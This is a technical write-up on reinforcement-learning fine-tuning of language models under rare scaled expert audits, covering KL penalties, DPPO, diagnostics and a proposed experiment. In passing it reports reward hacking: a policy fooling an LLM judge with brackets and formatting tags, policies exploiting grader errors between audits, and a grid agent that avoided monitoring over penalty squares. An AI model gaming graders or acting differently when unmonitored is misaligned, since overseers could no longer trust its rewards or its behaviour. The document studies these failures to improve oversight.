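An older result suggests that stopping training early can have the same effect as a KL penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), policies trained with different KL penalties had the same true quality at the same distance from the starting model. The penalty only made them stop improving sooner. According to the paper, this result may depend heavily on the training settings. To know when to stop, a developer also needs a good measure of true quality during the run, which requires more audits when an expert is the judge.

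### Limiting drift from the sampling policy

Teams that drop the reference penalty usually keep another restraint that compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch. The two can differ because batches are reused or samples are old, and also because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities from identical weights. In the terminal-agent runs, instability increased once a task took more than 10 turns, and pilot runs with fewer than 5 turns did not show it. This fits Lambert's argument that drift from the sampler is what breaks long runs.

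PPO already limits this drift by looking at the ratio between the new and old probability of each sampled token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the ratio with an estimate of the divergence between the two next-token distributions. The method is called Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, or DPPO. It ignores a token's gradient if two conditions hold:

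- the divergence at that position is above a threshold δ
- the update would push the token's probability further from its old value

All other updates go through, including any that bring the policy back towards the sampler. Calculating the divergence over a whole vocabulary takes a lot of compute, so DPPO approximates it. Ivison and colleagues used the simplest approximation, the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, with δ = 0.1.

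*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that a ratio limit is too strict with unlikely tokens and too lax with likely ones. Suppose the choice of one token decides whether an answer is good or bad, and the token that leads to the bad answer has a probability of 3.3%. With its usual settings, PPO stops pushing that token down once its probability reaches about 2.6%. DPPO at δ = 0.1 never stops, because even a fall to zero changes the probability by only 0.033. DPPO therefore doesn't limit an expert's correction of an uncommon fault. It also doesn't limit the damage when a mistaken audit wipes out an uncommon good answer, and a bad answer can rise from 0.1% to 10% before DPPO intervenes.

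Neither limit restrains the first step on a fresh batch, because the policy and the sampler are still the same apart from numerical differences. The divergence is therefore close to zero, and every token passes. If the program takes one step per batch, a scaled reward of −100 has its full effect. The remedy is still smaller steps or bigger batches.

*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes that DPPO measures distance with the full divergence but still judges the direction of an update from the one sampled token, and proposes a replacement for that single-token test. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats PPO, DPPO and other methods as members of one family, and finds that results depend strongly on the divergence and the formula used to estimate it.

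Unlike the reference, the sampler moves along with the policy, so limiting the policy's distance from the sampler slows each change but never reverses it. An expert's corrections therefore last, but so does slow drift in a bad direction, since many small permitted steps can add up to a large one.

### Why success without a penalty may not carry over to rare audits

The terminal agents learned from tests that graded every attempt. Each batch had 256 attempts, 32 at each of 8 tasks. If 5% of the attempts had suddenly become defective in a way the tests could detect, about 13 failures would have appeared in the next batch. An expert who audits 1% of the same attempts would find a defective one about every eight batches. The average gradient would be right in both cases, but the policy could move a long way in the wrong direction before the expert saw the problem.

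The effect of a KL penalty depends on the quality of the reward as well as its frequency. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The penalty made little difference when a rule compared final answers (72.9% accuracy without it and 72.4% with it), but it made a large difference when a small language model was the judge (1.9% without it and 55.5% with it). In similar runs with a smaller policy, the model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags.

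Runs with expert audits often resemble the second case. Between audits, an automatic grader or a learned reward model may provide the only reward, and experts audit the run because that grader makes mistakes. If the policy learns to exploit those mistakes, only the penalty restrains it until an audit catches the problem.

Other experiments also found that a weak penalty was better than none. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces, where the scoring program can recognize only some of the correct actions. Without a penalty, the policy's outputs lost much of their variety, and offline test scores became less predictive of how well the agent completed real tasks. Shah and colleagues' runs on samples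 from an older policy, described earlier, were also unstable without a KL term. A coefficient as small as 0.0001 would barely affect an expert's correction as long as the expert's reward reaches the optimizer at full size, so it is worth keeping one to guard against instability.

Ackermann and colleagues propose a different replacement, which penalizes the squared size of the reward gradient and so steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. It beat the KL penalty in their main comparisons and raised accuracy with the unreliable judge to 67.8%. However, it is poorly suited to scaled audits, because squaring a noisy gradient adds its variance to the result, and a 1% audit rate multiplies the variance from the expert's reward by about 100. The method would mostly penalize batches for containing an audit.

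The table compares the options in the two-response example, assuming that β = 0.5 wherever there is a penalty and that the expert's reward reaches the optimizer at full size.

| Option | Bad-answer rate at the optimum | Drift between audits | Noise from the restraint | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty on every response | 3.3% | Towards the original model | Low | Clipping or normalization shrinks the audits and not the penalty |
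| Penalty on audited responses only | 3.3% | None | High in long responses | Overshooting, and other rewards act unopposed between audits |
| Reference resets | 3.3%, then 0.46%, then 0.06% | Towards the latest copy | Low | Faults that the audits missed become part of the reference |
| Moving-average reference | Keeps falling towards zero | Towards the recent average | Low | The reference absorbs missed faults gradually |
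| No penalty | Zero | None | None | Nothing reverses chance shifts or cheating |
| Limit on drift from the sampler | Zero | None | Low | Small steps add up over a long run |

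## Checking whether the penalty is undoing expert corrections

When expert corrections fade, the failure rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause. β may be too high, the estimator may pull too hard on rejected answers, the controller may raise β at the wrong time, or clipping and normalization may shrink the effect of the audits. Another reward may be reinforcing the fault again. A few extra measurements during training narrow down the cause, and three tests can distinguish between most of the remaining causes.

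### What to log

The check uses a fixed set of responses that the expert has rejected. Every few updates, the program computes their log-probabilities under the current policy. This takes one forward pass, needs no new labels and has no sampling noise. If the policy becomes twice as likely to give a rejected response, that response's log-probability rises by 0.69.

The log-probability of a long response also changes for reasons unrelated to the fault. A drift in wording of 0.02 nats per token changes the log-probability of a 500-token response by 10 nats, whereas the correction from 20% to 3.3% in the two-response example lowers the bad answer's log-probability by only 1.8 nats. A better measure is therefore the log-odds of a rejected answer against an accepted answer to the same prompt or, if a single token determines which answer is given, the log-odds at that token. In the example, the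 log-odds are −1.39 at the reference and −3.39 at the optimum. A rise to −2.20 would mean the bad-answer rate had climbed back to 10%.

The policy may also learn to avoid the exact responses it was punished for while repeating the same fault in different wording. To check for this, a developer can keep a random tenth of the audits out of training and use them only for measurement. The program then has to divide the other audited rewards by 0.9q instead of q.

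If a controller sets β, a plot of β against the number of updates since the last audited fault can show whether it is working against the expert. If β rises after each fault, the controller is strengthening the penalty against the correction. Because chance decides which batches contain an audit, a consistent difference in β after batches with and without one must be an effect of the audits. This test needs a long run, because in the earlier example with 64 responses per batch, only about one audited batch in 23 contains a fault. Looking only at audited faults gives a larger but biased difference, because the expert catches more faults when the failure rate is already high.

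KL should also be logged separately for updates soon after an audit and for all other updates. The post-audit group has to start with the batch after the audited one, because the policy generated the audited batch before the correction. A jump in KL that then fades suggests the penalty is reversing the correction. If KL is equally high long after any audit, other rewards are probably causing the divergence. A narrow correction may not show up in an average over all prompts, so KL on the prompts it concerns should be plotted separately.

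Expert corrections are fading if, over several hundred updates, the KL gradient's total pull on the rejected answers is larger than the reward gradient's total push. The sizes of the two gradients in individual updates are easy to misread because they differ greatly even in a healthy run. At the optimum in the example, the reward gradient is zero in most updates and about 48 times the average KL gradient when the expert catches a fault.

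Recording each gradient before and after clipping also gives the share c of the audited reward that remains after clipping. If clipping cuts audited gradients from 20 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, c is 0.05, and the share of bad answers in the example settles at 18.4% instead of 3.3%.

The share of batches with a negative KL estimate helps check the estimate itself. A negative value from k2 or k3 means there is a bug. With k1, the normal share depends on the batch size and the true KL. At the optimum in the example, it is 23% for batches of eight and about 0.5% for batches of 64. A much higher share suggests that an older policy generated the responses or that the program loaded the wrong reference model.

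The overall KL curve is less informative. Lambert writes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. He also shows a healthy run with β at zero, in which the reward climbs while KL rises and then fluctuates. Many narrow corrections could be lost without showing up in a curve like that.

### Counting failures with fresh labels

The log-probabilities cover only known faults. To find out whether failures have become more common overall, the expert has to grade new responses, and this takes many labels. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of labels per arm:

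n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.03)²

n = 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009 ≈ 745

So each arm needs about 750 labels, or 1,500 in total. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 per arm. The ordinary audits cover only 1% of each 64-response batch, so collecting 750 labels would take nearly 1,200 updates, and the policy changes in the meantime. The expert therefore needs a separate sample to label from each checkpoint.

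The calculation also compares two checkpoints, not two training methods. The failure rate swings between audited faults, so two checkpoints from the same run could differ significantly. Comparing methods requires several seeds and several checkpoints from each run.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, recommend logging a trusted reward alongside the training reward and reporting both the final and the best checkpoint. They advise against relying on the policy's entropy to judge whether training is going well. When the trusted reward comes from an expert, most of the monitoring between the occasional large samples has to rely on the rejected responses.

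### Stopping the audits on a copy of the run

The developer can directly measure how strongly the penalty pulls the policy back by stopping the audits for a set number of updates and tracking whether the rejected responses regain probability. Running this test on copies of one checkpoint leaves the main run unaffected. One copy keeps the audits, one drops them, and one drops both the audits and the KL penalty. If the run has a controller, a fourth copy drops the audits and freezes β at its current value.

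Some regain is normal, because without audits the penalty pulls the policy all the way back to the reference. In the example with a learning rate of 1, about one in twenty gaps between audited faults is longer than 144 updates. A gap of 144 updates would raise the bad-answer rate from 3.3% back to almost 20%, even with a correct estimator. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same gap would raise it only to 3.4%.

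The speed of the return is more informative. If audits have pushed the bad answer's probability down to 0.1% before the pause, it takes about 390 updates to return to 1% with β at 0.5 and the correct KL gradient. With k3 in the loss, it takes about 24, and most of the rise comes in one or two large jumps when the policy happens to give the bad answer.

The test needs the copy without a penalty because another reward can also bring back a fault that experts corrected. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained models with checkers that contained deliberate errors. They report that using a trusted checker every 10 steps turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing complete collapse took a trusted check every 2 steps, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the error. If a similarly flawed grader scores responses between expert audits, the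 rejected responses will regain probability even with β at zero, and changing the penalty won't help.

### Repeating the run with β fixed at the controller's average

This test separates the effect of β's timing from the effect of its level. The new run starts from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and audit probability, but holds β at the average value the controller used while corrections faded. A plain average is appropriate because each update is proportional to β. If β climbed from 0.2 to 1.2, an average over the whole run would be far below its value while corrections faded.

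The difference may be small. If the controller's timing makes the average pull 20% stronger, the bad-answer rate in the example settles at about 4.5% instead of 3.3%. Detecting that difference would take about 3,800 fresh labels per run, so the log-odds of the rejected answers are the better measure, though they also need to be averaged over several seeds.

### Revealing a known reward at random

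The most complete test compares two runs on a task with a reliable automatic checker, such as arithmetic. In one run, the policy receives the true reward for every response. In the other, it receives each reward with probability q, scaled like an audit reward. Both runs use the same fixed β and should settle at the same failure rate. Because labels are free, the developer can check 10,000 responses from each run, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points for a failure rate of 3.3%.

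A second pair of runs, with β set to zero, shows how much of any difference comes from noise. Without a penalty, the run with few revealed rewards should eventually catch up, even if something shrinks those rewards. With a penalty, lowering the learning rate helps distinguish noise from shrunken audit rewards, because it reduces only the effect of noise.

The task should resemble the real one in how often the fault occurs and how many tokens determine it, because k3's effect depends on both. The choice of model also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. With such a model, a run could appear successful even if the model learned nothing from the audits.

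The table shows which result points to each cause.

| Cause | Audits stopped | β fixed at the average | Known reward revealed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Rejected answers return much faster than β predicts | Corrections still fade, and failures settle above the rate β predicts | Both runs agree with each other but miss the predicted rate |
| Controller | They return more slowly when β is frozen | Corrections last | The runs differ only when the controller is on |
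| Coefficient | They return at the predicted speed, and the copy with audits sits at the predicted rate, which is too high | Corrections still fade, to the predicted rate | Both runs reach the predicted rate, which is too high |
| Shrunken audit update | They return at the predicted speed, but the copy with audits sits above the predicted rate | Corrections still fade, and failures settle above the predicted rate | Only the run with few revealed rewards misses the predicted rate |

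Revealing a known reward distinguishes a wrong estimator from a shrunken audit update, because a wrong estimator also affects the fully rewarded run. The fixed-β run cannot separate the two, since both leave the failure rate too high.

### Experiments with rewards seen only sometimes

Researchers have studied rare rewards for years, mostly without a KL penalty. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the learner chooses when to observe its reward, and each observation subtracts from its score. In simple choice problems lasting 10,000 rounds, the deduction was 2 or 50 units. A rule that weighed the deductions needed to change the learner's choice against the likely benefit never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked more reliably across the two deduction sizes. In small navigation tasks with 4,096 episodes and deductions of 1 or 10, never observing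 the reward did remarkably well in one task at the larger deduction. Krueger and colleagues call the work preliminary.

In the simple choice problems, the best strategy is to explore for a while and then stop for good. This works because the learner, unlike a policy under a KL penalty, keeps what it has learned.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) tested what a learner should do when rewards are missing. An agent crossed a three-by-three grid to reach a goal worth 1, and some squares were worth −10. In two versions, the agent could see its reward for a deduction of 0.2 per step. In a third, it had to press a button to turn monitoring on or off. Each method trained for 10,000 steps with 100 random seeds.

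Treating unseen rewards as zero failed in all three versions. The agent learned to walk over the penalty squares unmonitored and to ask for monitoring only when it expected a positive reward. Skipping updates with unseen rewards also failed, because the agent always sought monitoring. Only learning to predict the missing rewards gave the best policy every time. When rewards were noisy, this method took up to twice as long as a learner that saw every reward.

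Scaled audits also set unseen rewards to zero, but random selection keeps the policy from exploiting this as the agent did. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the work to rewards that may never be visible. Its agent learns what makes rewards visible and plans accordingly.

In an earlier experiment, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*) gave simulated robots a reward in some environments and none in others. Their objective included an entropy term, which favours random actions much as a KL penalty favours the reference model's responses. The robots did better when the method inferred the missing reward from their own successful behaviour than when it fitted a reward function to the labelled cases alone. But the environment determined whether a reward was available, so the experiment had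 no random audit or scaling.

The closest experiment with language models is in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on about 17,400 mathematics problems. They obtained true answers for 20% of the problems and used the majority vote of the model's own responses as the answer for the rest. The table gives average scores over six mathematics tests.

| Source of reward | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
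|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority vote for the rest | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for a chosen 20%, reliable votes kept, others dropped | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random 20% of the problems hardly helped, mostly because of wrong votes on the other 80%. Training on the labelled problems alone worked better than adding the votes. This supports setting unseen rewards to zero rather than filling them in with poor guesses.

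The mathematics runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain the fading scores. Training on logic puzzles was unstable without a penalty, so the researchers added a KL loss with a coefficient of 0.01. Those runs had both sparse true rewards and a penalty, but the researchers did not scale the rewards by 1/q or compare different coefficients. Scaling would have had no effect, because they labelled whole groups of responses and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would have cancelled it. Gupta and Joshi note that corrections for noisy graders are applied after this division for the same reason.

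Zhu and colleagues also use a majority vote for unlabelled prompts, without a factor of 1/q. *Range-GRPO* (2026) combines 1,024 labelled mathematics prompts with 1,024 unlabelled prompts from a general-knowledge test. It did better than a fully supervised run on tests close to its labelled material. In both designs, every prompt can have some reward, so the penalty is not left to act alone between audits.

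Grading errors also affect the balance between reward and penalty. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) model a grader that randomly rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. These errors multiply the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers by J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. J is the same grading quality that Rad and colleagues measured, and it plays the same role as c, the share of an audited reward that gets through. With β fixed, El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the policy settles at a lower success rate than it would with a perfect grader. It still does better than the reference as long as J is positive.

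Gupta and Joshi used a KL penalty and report that random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Rad and colleagues used no penalty, and weaker grading mainly slowed learning. This contrast fits the theory, but it isn't clean evidence because Gupta and Joshi's noisy runs trained for a fixed number of passes and lacked PPO's limit on probability changes. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points.

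How the errors are distributed within a group also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of a clean run. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. An expert who reads single responses also adds noise at the level of individual responses, although audit noise averages out, while flipped rewards leave a bias.

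### The missing experiment

Neither these studies nor the audit runs of Li and colleagues combine scaled rare audits with a KL penalty, fixed or adaptive.

| Study | When the true reward is seen | Scaled by 1/q | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | When the learner pays | No | No |
| Parisi and colleagues | When the agent is monitored | No | No |
| Finn and colleagues | In some environments | No | Entropy term instead |
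| *When Self-Belief Misleads*, mathematics | 20% of prompts | No | No |
| *When Self-Belief Misleads*, logic puzzles | 20% of prompts | No | Yes, 0.01 |
| Li and colleagues | 28% of passing answers | Yes | No |

The missing experiment would extend the known-reward test. It needs a task with a reliable checker and prompts on which the reference model fails about 20% of the time. If each failure gets a reward of −1, a β of 0.64 should reduce the failure rate to 5%. The program would reveal 1% of the rewards and multiply them by 100. With 512 responses per batch, it would reveal about one failure per update at first and about one every four updates near the optimum. Over 2,000 updates, that would be at least 500 failures.

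Eight settings would cover the main questions:

- all rewards revealed and 1% revealed, with k1 in the reward and β at 0.64
- the same pair with β at zero
- the same pair with k3 in the loss and β at 0.64
- 1% revealed, with a controller whose target is the KL that the fixed-β run reached
- 1% revealed, with k2 in the loss and rewards divided by each group's standard deviation

Five seeds for each setting would take 40 runs. Adding a second model family would double that, but it seems worthwhile, since Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Each run would end with 500 updates in which the program reveals nothing, to measure how quickly the corrections fade.

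For a fault that depends on a single token, the formulas predict that both runs with k1 in the reward will end near 5% failures, and both runs with k3 in the loss near 8%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation should leave the rate at about 19%, almost where it started. If the two k1 runs ended at clearly different rates even with small steps, something missing from the one-parameter example would be breaking the guarantee in the full-sized model. The first things to check would be shared parameters and the Adam optimizer.
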